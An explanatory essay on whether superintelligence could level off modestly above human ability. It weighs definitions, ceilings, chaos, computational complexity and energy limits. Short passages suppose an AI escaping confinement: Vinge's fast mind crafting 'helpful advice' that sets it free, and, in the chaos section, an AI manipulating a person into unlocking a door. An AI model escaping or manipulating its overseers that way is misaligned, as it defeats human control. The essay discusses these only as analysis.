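# Could superintelligence stop at a modest level above humans, and what would a world of many such systems look like?

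## What counts as modestly superhuman and what counts as godlike

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that outperforms the best human minds at almost all intellectual work. The term covers an enormous range of ability. A modestly superhuman system would do mathematics, law or engineering somewhat better than the best person in each field, much as that person does it somewhat better than a good colleague. A godlike system could routinely cure any disease or escape from any locked laboratory. Many forecasts go straight from the first level to the second, on the assumption that an AI that has overtaken people will keep improving.

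*Moderately superhuman AI* beats the best human experts at almost all intellectual work, by a margin comparable to the gaps between people. *Godlike AI* is AI that a forecaster assumes is so capable that no practical problem, opponent or safeguard can stop or delay it. A *bounded scenario* is a future with many moderately superhuman systems and nothing far above them, while an *unbounded scenario* has at least one godlike system. "Godlike" describes a system's ability relative to the obstacles around it, which is different from a test score, and treating the two as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

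### Sixty years of definitions

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, gives the oldest definition still in use. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The process behind it is now called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. Good's definition does not quantify "far surpass", and his argument does not determine how many rounds of improvement will happen before the next one becomes too hard to find.

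Good's description could fit two quite different machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used the name weak superhumanity for a human-like mind that runs faster. A person given enough time could think anything such a mind thinks. Vinge still doubted that anyone could confine it. If it thought a million times faster than the people confining it, it would complete a year of thought in about half a minute of their time, and within a few such years it could work out some "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

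In Vinge's scheme, strong superhumanity requires a better mind as well as a faster one. He admitted that its nature is hard to state and used an analogy to illustrate it. If a dog's mind ran at very high speed for a thousand dog years, it is doubtful that it would produce any human insight. This suggests that speed is a poor substitute for quality. It is less clear how well the analogy applies to people, since they write things down and build on one another's results, and a thousand years of human thought has clearly produced new insights.

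In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and far more intelligent in kind (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips" that of any existing thinking system across many general fields (EA Forum). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, compares the forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

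In a bounded scenario, only the quality of the systems' intelligence is modest. They may still be very fast, and a very large number of *copies* (running instances of a trained model) may operate at once. Bostrom distinguishes the direct reach of speed, collective and quality superintelligence, meaning the tasks each is suited to, from their indirect reach, meaning what each could do by first building the others. He thinks all three have the same indirect reach. If he is right, a world of many fast but modestly superhuman systems would last only until they built something better, unless a limit on capability or a decision not to build it prevented that.

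Steve Newman calls the lower end of the range "intermediate superintelligence" in a GPT-4-era essay of that name, published in Second Thoughts. He uses the term for the point at which AI begins to modestly exceed human ability at almost all economically meaningful tasks, and contrasts it with systems that would be to people as people are to mice. He expects this stage to last for years if not decades and to give people practice in managing machines that are in some ways smarter than they are. If the stage turns out to be very long, or never ends, the result is a bounded scenario.

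AI Futures (2025), the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines an AI as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. To measure these leads, the group imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the actual population, as if from parallel Earths, then converts the AI's percentile among them into standard deviations on a bell curve. If the best human in some field is four standard deviations above the median, or about one person in 32,000, the AI must be twelve above it, a level that about one person in 5.6 × 10³² would reach on a bell curve. Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived. The definition is exact and starts from human differences, but the level it requires is far too rare to appear in any population anyone could observe,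 and rarity doesn't measure how much more work gets done.

Even so, "moderately superhuman" covers at most about twice the human gap. Other definitions start superintelligence much higher. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, reserves the term for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so perhaps ten times faster. The report places systems that match human experts but don't surpass them between ordinary human-level AI and superintelligence. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* also starts superintelligence above what large groups of top experts could do together. One forecaster may therefore call a system superintelligent when another would call it an intermediate stage, and two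 people who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive may be predicting different things.

The scale used by Genewein and colleagues has one more level, Universal AI, a mathematical agent that achieves the best possible average performance over every task a computer could in principle pose. No computer can carry out the calculation this requires, so real systems can only approach it. The researchers also say that even a system above their high bar would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", so godlike AI is not simply the next level up.

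### Capability, achievement and permission

Arguments about superintelligence often shift between three different questions: how capable a system can become, how much that capability achieves in the world, and how far people will let it go.

How capable a system can become depends on whether there is a *ceiling*, a level that capability does not pass because of physics, mathematics, data or method. How much more a smarter system achieves depends on the *returns to intelligence*. Newman gives two examples of low returns. A crane operator needs skill but can lift no faster than the crane, and an AI researcher, however clever, has to wait for expensive hardware to finish training a model. He also explains how returns can be high. If a weaker programmer's plan has twice as many steps and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Extending his reasoning to five layers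 of planning gives a factor of 32. AI research mixes both sorts of work, and Newman could not say whether a superintelligent system's productivity advantage there would be closer to a factor of three or a thousand.

A *limit by agreement* is a level that developers or governments decide AI should not pass, though it could. Such a limit is political and doesn't determine how capable AI could become. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions several possible restrictions on self-improvement, including a cap on how much capability may rise in a month and enforced pauses at set levels. Earlier writers saw little merit in such ideas. Good opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge thought that laws against superhuman machines would merely ensure that someone else got them first,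 because the economic and military advantage is too great.

A godlike system appears only if capability keeps rising, the returns stay high, and nobody stops it. The unbounded scenario therefore depends on more conditions than the modest one, though all three could still hold.

### Where the climb might stop

Ord's paper is mainly a mathematical model of how fast AI-led research could raise AI capabilities, but near the end he lists six kinds of ceiling where the rise might level off.

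The highest level is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn facts about the world. It could also lose unbalanced games. In chess, for example, a player with only a king ordinarily loses to a competent player with a king and queen, however intelligent the first player is. A perfect reasoner might also be unable to predict chaotic systems far ahead.

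The next level down is the most intelligence possible per unit of resource. Even with ideal hardware and algorithms, a mind confined to the solar system could draw on only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Growth beyond the solar system would be slow. Ord notes that it would also be cubic, because an expansion at a fixed top speed fills a sphere whose volume rises with the cube of the elapsed time. A mind with a galaxy's resources might be smarter than one with a star's, but it would take a very long time to arise.

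Other ceilings come from the hardware and algorithmic paradigms that engineers use today. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the computation that physics allows for the same resources. Genewein and colleagues point out, for instance, that analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital. Similarly, an optimal neural network may use its computing power less efficiently than some method that nobody has yet invented. For example, even the best possible network might need ten thousand examples to learn what the other method would learn from ten.

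Training data also sets a limit. The data that developers have, or could collect along the way, leaves out much of what people never put into words, such as how healthy tissue feels under a surgeon's fingers, and much local context, such as why one office handles its accounts in an odd order. Much recent progress also rests on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, such as a formal proof, and rewards the right ones. Ord worries that performance may level off in fields where a program can't judge the work, such as novel writing.

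Finally, the ascent may stall before any of these because of some weakness in the AI that starts it. Ord gives the example of an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. The agent might make some improvements, but Ord thinks the process is very unlikely to take off if the model itself doesn't change.

These ceilings differ in how long they would last. No discovery will remove the limit of intelligence itself, but a limit that comes from silicon chips or neural networks lasts only until somebody finds a replacement, which could take five years or a century. A bounded scenario that depended on such a limit would last only as long. Ord complains that discussions of self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume that it stops only at the highest possible level, and then model the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly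 rational. Self-improvement might stop well below that level, and systems that started out different might stop at different levels. But Ord doesn't estimate how high any of the six ceilings is, so the list by itself gives no reason to think that the lowest is close to human ability.

### Why "twice as smart" has no agreed meaning

It is fairly clear what it means to double a mind's speed or the number of copies, but less clear what it means to double its quality. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, and ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one, but it is not obvious what a person of ten times the quality would be.

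Ord traces the difficulty to two sources. The first is that researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Some measure what a system can do, while the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a machine that needed a lot of data to reach a given level would rate lower than one that needed little. The second, which gets less attention, is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not show how far apart they are. Somebody would still have to assign the numbers, and different sets of numbers can fit the same ranking.

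Chess has about the best scale of ability that exists, and the trouble shows up there too. Players carry Elo ratings, and a player who leads an opponent by *d* points has an expected score, with a draw as half a point, of

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 gives 64%. Elo is built on a simpler measure called Bradley-Terry strength, where the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. A player's Elo rating is a constant times the logarithm of that strength, with the constant set so that every 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

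| Elo lead | Odds in favour | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 Elo points a year, its rating rises linearly, while its odds against that opponent grow exponentially, by a third every year. Its expected score climbs from 50% to about 95% in a decade and can then rise only slightly further. Ord notes that chess progress has been roughly linear in Elo but could just as well be called exponential in odds, and that it is unclear which description is best. Claims that AI is "only improving linearly" or that it is "exploding" may therefore reflect only the choice of scale.

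The same is true of reliability. If a system's error rate falls from one task in ten to one in a hundred and then to one in a thousand, the average run between failures grows tenfold each time, while the share of tasks done correctly rises only from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. At perfect reliability, the average run is infinite but the share of correct tasks is just 100%. Ord notes that a widely used measure from the evaluation organisation METR is somewhat like the average run between failures. It tracks the length of task that an AI can complete, based on the time a person would need. An infinite score would mean flawless work on the kinds of task in the test, not infinite intelligence.

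Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score as a reference point. The score is a system's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones, so "twice the score" has a definite meaning. But nobody can compute it exactly, and the researchers do not use it literally. Two systems with equal averages may also differ greatly on any task that a person cares about.

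"Modest" therefore has to be defined task by task, starting with the *headroom*, the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because an ordinary adult can play it perfectly. Newman observes that computers are better than people by an astronomical factor at multiplying large numbers. He judged their lead in chess to be real but far smaller, and he saw no lead in software engineering. His judgment on software engineering is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-run translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

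How much a given margin matters also depends on the task. Suppose that in some game the best human leads the median professional by 400 Elo points and, loosely following the AI Futures definition, an AI leads the best human by twice that, or 800 points. The AI's lead is of the same order as the gap between the two humans, yet the best human would score only about one point in every hundred games against it. A system with a comparable edge in ability might finish hardly sooner than a competent person in a one-step clerical job, or in a clinical trial that has to wait a year for patients' results.

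## The case that intelligence gains little above the human level

Five arguments, from physics, computer science, philosophy, psychology and biology, support the view that a mind much better than the best human one would gain little from the extra intelligence. Such an argument may set a ceiling on capability, or it may only give reasons to expect low returns, which can rise when someone rearranges the task. Proponents don't always say which they mean.

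### Chaos and chance

In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's picture of the present is off by a small amount δ, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. After a time *t* the error is δe^(λ*t*), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow in that system. Setting this equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

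T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The formula has no term for the forecaster's intelligence. It depends on the starting error only through a logarithm, so measuring the present more precisely extends the forecast very little. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Instruments ten times as precise then add (ln 10)/λ to the forecast, or about 6.6 days, and instruments a million times as precise add about 40 days.

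Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, use this result against Laplace's 1814 idea of an intellect that knows every force and position and can therefore calculate the whole future. They argue that quantum uncertainty rules out perfect measurement, and that chaos magnifies whatever uncertainty remains. They point out that a task can have little room for improvement even if people do it badly, because no mind could do it well.

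Pinball is one task where more intelligence would help little, according to AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the size of a disk. Aiming ten times as precisely makes the ball predictable for less than one and a half more bounces.

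For the weather, the formula even overstates the value of better measurement, because it assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, while in the atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest. The two-day doubling time is also only a round figure. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, give doubling times from about one day to nearly six, depending on the model and the stage of the forecast. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes the extreme case, a forecast horizon that stays fixed however small the initial uncertainty. This could happen if each doubling took half as long as the one after it. If the last doubling before a forecast fails took two days, the one before it one day, and so on, all the doublings together would take no more than four days, however precise the initial measurements.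 Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

Better methods can still improve forecasts when better instruments no longer help. Neural networks now rival the best physics-based weather models. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to training data that omit small, fast motions. A network trained on such data learns how those motions affect large-scale weather without inheriting their rapid error growth. The researchers tested the idea on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. When a network was trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced moments, its errors grew about an eighth as fast as those in the true system. It also forecast the slow variables about seven times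 better than a network trained on everything. On records of the real atmosphere, their network's forecasts stayed useful for 9.1 days, still short of the traditional two-week limit.

Vonich and Hakim made useful weather forecasts more than 30 days ahead, but only with hindsight. They adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, a neural network, until its forecasts matched what had happened in 2020. This cut the error in ten-day forecasts by 86%. When they gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different network, the error fell by at most 21%, which suggests that much of the adjustment made up for GraphCast's own faults. Nobody yet knows whether forecasters could find such starting conditions in advance.

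Chaos may limit how well an AI could predict people. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that when neurons behave chaotically, errors typically multiply within a second. An AI could not then simulate someone's brain, test a thousand sentences on it and pick the one that makes that person unlock a door. It might have to rely on rules of thumb about human behaviour, as a good salesman does, though perhaps better ones.

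In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view without chaos theory. They argue that many tasks have a high irreducible error, caused by randomness in the events themselves, and that people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that evidence has refuted each prediction or soon will.

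The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. An observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and others later found ways of combining forecasts that did better still. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have less room left to improve than most fields. People have misjudged the limit before. That is a good reason to doubt that it lies at the human level, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is now.

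The best reply to the chaos argument is that people can often steer, or build around, what they can't predict. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, whose swings are chaotic. Shaking it at high frequency holds it upright, where its behaviour is predictable. Feedback can also control a chaotic system. If errors double every two days, they grow by only 41% in one day, so an engineer who measures and corrects them daily never needs a long forecast, provided the corrections are strong enough. AI Impacts itself notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, though they would have to adjust their inputs daily.

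Planners can also avoid chaos. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests asking an AI for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. A good pinball player similarly keeps the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. A critic of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objects that the 12-bounce calculation doesn't show the limit of playing skill. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that people have achieved a lot even though chaos limits their plans too. To show that AI could achieve little more, one would also have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding.

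So chaos firmly limits one capability, the detailed long-range prediction of particular events. For broader aims, it only lowers the returns to intelligence, by an amount that depends on how much of a plan relies on such predictions. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less over long horizons. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts thinks the benefit of extra intelligence probably falls in chaotic settings but doubts that it falls close to zero. It also notes that the Swedish pattern would appear if executives needed both charisma and intelligence and few people had a lot of both.

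### Combinatorial explosion

The number of possibilities to consider often grows much faster than anyone's ability to consider them. In a typical chess position a player has about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn, means examining about 35^*d* lines of play. If a program gets a thousand times more computation, it can search *x* half-moves deeper, where

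35^*x* = 1,000, so *x* = ln 1,000 / ln 35 ≈ 1.9

The faster machine sees roughly one more move by each side.

Outside games, the standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Computer scientists class it as NP-hard, and the running time of every known method that always finds the exact answer rises very steeply as the list grows. The technologist Ramez Naam makes the same point about chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. He thinks building better minds is probably a problem of this kind.

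Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out the assumptions behind this argument. Most important problems would have to be intractable, so that a better mind could solve only slightly larger instances of them. The benefit of solving those larger instances would have to be small, and it would have to stay small over time. Branwen thinks each of these assumptions is false or questionable.

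Intractability usually applies to exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. *10 quick takes about AGI* also objects to using complexity theory to set practical limits, since its results mainly concern fully general methods and how they behave in the limit. The standard pruning method in chess programs skips lines that a competent opponent would never allow. With pruning at its best, each extra half-move multiplies the computation by about 6 instead of 35, so the same thousandfold gain in computation lets the program search nearly four half-moves deeper.

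An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that it can always locate itself without a better vision algorithm.

Branwen's strongest point is that small advantages compound. In 2016 the chess engine Komodo had an Elo rating of about 3358, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% against him. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Advantages can also compound outside games. If a project has ten stages whose results multiply, an agent that does each stage 10% better than its rival ends with a result about 2.6 times as large.

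The success of approximation also gives some support to the view that returns are low. When a method that uses little computation comes within 0.05% of the best possible route, a far more intelligent route planner can save at most another 0.05%. Such small gains can still produce high returns where many of them multiply, or where the winner takes everything, as in chess. They matter much less to a firm whose routes are already nearly perfect and whose lorries are still delayed by traffic.

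Complexity theory implies limits on some tasks, because no realistic computer can find exact answers to the largest and worst cases. Logic implies similar limits. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025), for example, argues that no algorithmic agent can, in general, compute its own maximum prediction horizon. But these limits apply to people and machines alike, and their existence doesn't show how close people are to reaching them. On most practical problems, they mean that each further gain takes more computation than the last, so the returns to computing power fall, but they don't set a point where progress stops.

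### Universality

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more fundamental reason to doubt that any mind could be far above the human one. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He draws on the theory of computation, where any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, so there is no higher kind of computer. Deutsch thinks minds work the same way. AI could be faster than people and remember more, but people can add speed and memory with tools, and no machine would have ideas that they could never understand. On his view, Vinge's dog gained no human insight however fast it thought because it was below the threshold of universality, which people have already crossed.

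Narayanan and Kapoor defend a related position on practical grounds. People today have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but vastly more power over their surroundings, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one more tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is the more intelligent of the two. They make an exception for tasks where speed matters a great deal, such as chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than accept the computer's move. They think few important tasks are like this.

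The main difficulty with universality is time. If an AI thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, a month of its work would take that person 83 years. A home computer from 1985 could in principle run a modern weather model, given enough added storage, but it would finish the forecast long after the period being forecast. Branwen imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, which could perhaps work out human civilisation. But no ant will ever have those resources, and even if one did, most of the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant.

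This reply does not refute a more limited version of Deutsch's claim. Following an explanation, such as a proof, usually takes much less time than finding it. People might therefore understand much of what faster minds discover, even if they could never have discovered it in time themselves. But universality limits only the kind of mind that can exist, not its speed or memory. Even if Deutsch is right about explanation, people could still lose every contest in which they had to act before they had finished thinking.

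### Situations and cultures

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. In his view, most of what makes a modern person capable comes from language, books, instruments and other people. A child who grew up without human company would not rediscover mathematics, however good the child's brain. If so, improving the brain alone would soon gain little, because another part of the system would be the bottleneck. Chollet also argued that no intelligence is fully general, because every mind is specialised for the problems it meets.

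Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember the locations of thousands of buried nuts, which few people could do. Different minds combine different abilities, and engineering involves trade-offs, so Kelly expected many specialised kinds of machine mind, with none superior to all the others. He also stressed that thinking alone can't replace experiments, which take time.

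Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that minds depend on their history. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and evolution gave them inner signals that steer them away from fatal mistakes. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Such values direct an organism's attention to what matters. Without them, Heylighen argues, an intelligence would face the frame problem, in which there are too many possibly relevant facts and outcomes for any physical computer to evaluate. In his view, language models have no such inner drives, but they pick up human values and knowledge from text and so can concentrate on what is relevant.

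Heylighen argues against the fear that AI will develop hostile goals of its own, but he accepts that programs may come to make better decisions than people. One could still extend his account into an argument for a limit near the human level. If an AI learns what is relevant from human writing, its judgment of relevance might become less reliable on questions that no human has written about. But an AI that also learns from the results of its own work, as a chess program does by playing against itself, has another source of guidance.

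The AI Futures Project answers the argument that intelligence has many dimensions by citing a spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues (2017), which uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a person. Size also has many dimensions, and it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet is larger on any sensible measure. Likewise, an AI that beat the best experts at almost every kind of intellectual work would be more intelligent for most purposes, even if a squirrel were better at some tasks.

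Chollet's point about culture is harder to dismiss, but it supports less than he hoped, because developers can improve an AI's surroundings along with the AI itself. A language model has already absorbed more of the written record than any person could read in a lifetime. Developers can also give it instruments, colleagues and a job, and it can write down results for other systems to use. Chollet's argument is mostly about the returns to intelligence. A better mind in an unchanged laboratory may achieve little more, and how much more it achieves depends on how quickly the laboratory can change.

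### Evolution and the size of the brain

People owe their position on Earth to intelligence. If even greater intelligence had helped our ancestors leave more descendants, one might expect natural selection to have produced it. Human brains stopped growing where they did, which would then suggest that further intelligence brought little benefit. This argument is attractive because it draws on evidence from a very long period of evolution.

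But the experiment had constraints that don't apply to data centres. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was hard to supply when people often went hungry. It runs on roughly 20 watts, while a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as about five million brains. Evolution can also improve a brain only through small changes, each of which has to work in a living animal, whereas engineers can discard a design and start again.

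Evolution also had little time. Estimates of the age of language vary widely, but 100,000 years would be only about 4,000 human generations. Evolution may not have finished responding to the advantages that language gave to clever people, and farming, writing and science are much more recent. The AI Futures Project notes that nothing on the African savannah selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests. Human ability also varies a great deal. If selection had pushed everyone to the best level a human brain can reach, there would be no large gap between a median mathematician and a great one.

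Branwen's comparison of animals shows how little one can infer from falling returns alone. People have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. An added neuron probably contributes less in a large brain than in a small one, but the extra neurons still had enormous consequences. The evolutionary argument gives some reason to think that, for hunter-gatherers, the extra food and more dangerous births that came with another cubic centimetre of brain roughly offset the gain in surviving children. It does not establish a cap on capability, and it is weak evidence about returns for a company that pays for electricity and sells the results.

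## The case that the ceiling lies far above people

People who expect the limit of intelligence to be far above the best human mind often argue from how human intelligence evolved. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that people are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation. Evolution raised intelligence slowly, and civilisation began soon after human intelligence evolved, by evolutionary standards, so human ability should be near the minimum that civilisation requires. It would be a coincidence if that minimum were also close to the maximum possible for any mind.

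Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sees "great visible headroom" above the human level. He notes that people play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot tigers, and that most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He also knows of no reason why building a better mind should suddenly become much harder just past the human level. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), list seven advantages a machine could have. Three are largely matters of physics: more computing resources, faster internal communication, and longer chains of steps. The other four are easy copying, editable code, copies that share goals, and more rational decisions.

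### What physics allows

A neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, while a wire carries them at roughly half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. *Brain Efficiency* points out that both gaps are factors of about a million. A nerve signal takes a thousandth of a second to cross 10 centimetres of brain. An electrical signal could travel 150 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as a large city could pass a message across itself sooner than a brain can.

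High speed also allows long chains of steps in which each depends on the one before. Yudkowsky imagines a conversation that has run without pause for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds. It would contain about 10¹² remarks. A processor from 2013 performs about 10¹⁴ steps in a day, though each is far simpler than a remark.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares turn the comparison into an estimate of thinking speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that a neuron fires 100 times a second, that a transistor switches a billion times a second, and that the work of one spike takes a thousand switches in a row:

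10⁹ / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

On these assumptions, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as an illustration of what existing hardware permits. The thousand switches cover only passing on a spike, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how much computation it takes to determine whether a neuron should fire.

A chip's clock rate is a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks, and existing systems come nowhere near it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives an example in which each token takes about 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens a second, which is not far from human reading speed. Moving data also takes a lot of energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites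 figures showing that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Fifty tokens a second reflects one design on one kind of hardware and is not a physical limit.

Energy sets a firmer limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 K, this comes to

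1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

At that limit, the brain's 20 watts, a figure Wang (2026) also gives in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. If so, the brain uses enough energy on each operation to erase about seven million bits at the limit.

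The estimate of 10¹⁵ is very uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* describes four ways to make such an estimate. Researchers can model the brain's mechanisms, compare parts of the brain with machines that do similar jobs, work from physical limits such as Landauer's, or start from how much information moves within the brain.

Even if the estimate is right, a machine might need more than a seven-millionth of the brain's power to do the same work, because a useful operation involves far more than one bit. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that an analog multiplication with 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 charge carriers, such as electrons. It estimates that the brain's synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt and its wiring about as much. The essay concludes that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the energy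 limit for a computer of its size.

Other estimates of how far the brain is from the Landauer limit vary much more widely. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, find that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times the limit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements in blowflies of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, about 17 million times the limit. The model by Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo that Wang discusses, presented in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, puts the whole brain at only 1.26 times the limit.

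Ma and Guo treat every new pattern of voltage as the erasure of the old one, which gives a minimum of 2.37 watts, compared with the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication. The estimates probably differ so much because they count different things as information. A better design could save little energy if most of the detail in those voltages matters to thought, but an enormous amount if most of it is incidental.

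A data centre, however, can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. *Brain Efficiency* argues that neurons are slow because slowness saves energy. Running an equivalent of the brain at a billion cycles a second instead of a thousand would raise its power use from about 10 watts to 10 megawatts. Packed into a skull, it would be hotter than the surface of the sun. A 100-megawatt data centre could power ten such machines and spread out their parts to cool them. The added distance would slow them somewhat, because a signal travels only about 15 centimetres in a billionth of a second.

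Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, conclude that energy rules out superintelligence on present chips. They estimate that it would need

12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ W

Here 12 watts is their figure for the power one brain uses, 2.7 × 10¹³ is how many times less efficient than brains they think chips are, 8 × 10⁹ is the world's population, and 3 is the factor by which the machine must outperform people, based on the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size. A machine that had to outperform just one brain by that factor would still need about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

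Stiefel and Coggan's result depends mainly on the efficiency figure, which comes from a simulation of mouse brain tissue that includes individual molecules. A machine need not copy a brain's chemistry to do the same job. They accept that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of a thousand, but insist that the amount of computation must stay the same, and that amount is uncertain. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, performed about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 21 megawatts. If a brain performs 10¹⁵, Frontier matched the raw computation of about 1,700 brains and used roughly 12 kilowatts for each. That is about a thousand times the power a brain uses, while their equation puts the figure at 27 trillion times.

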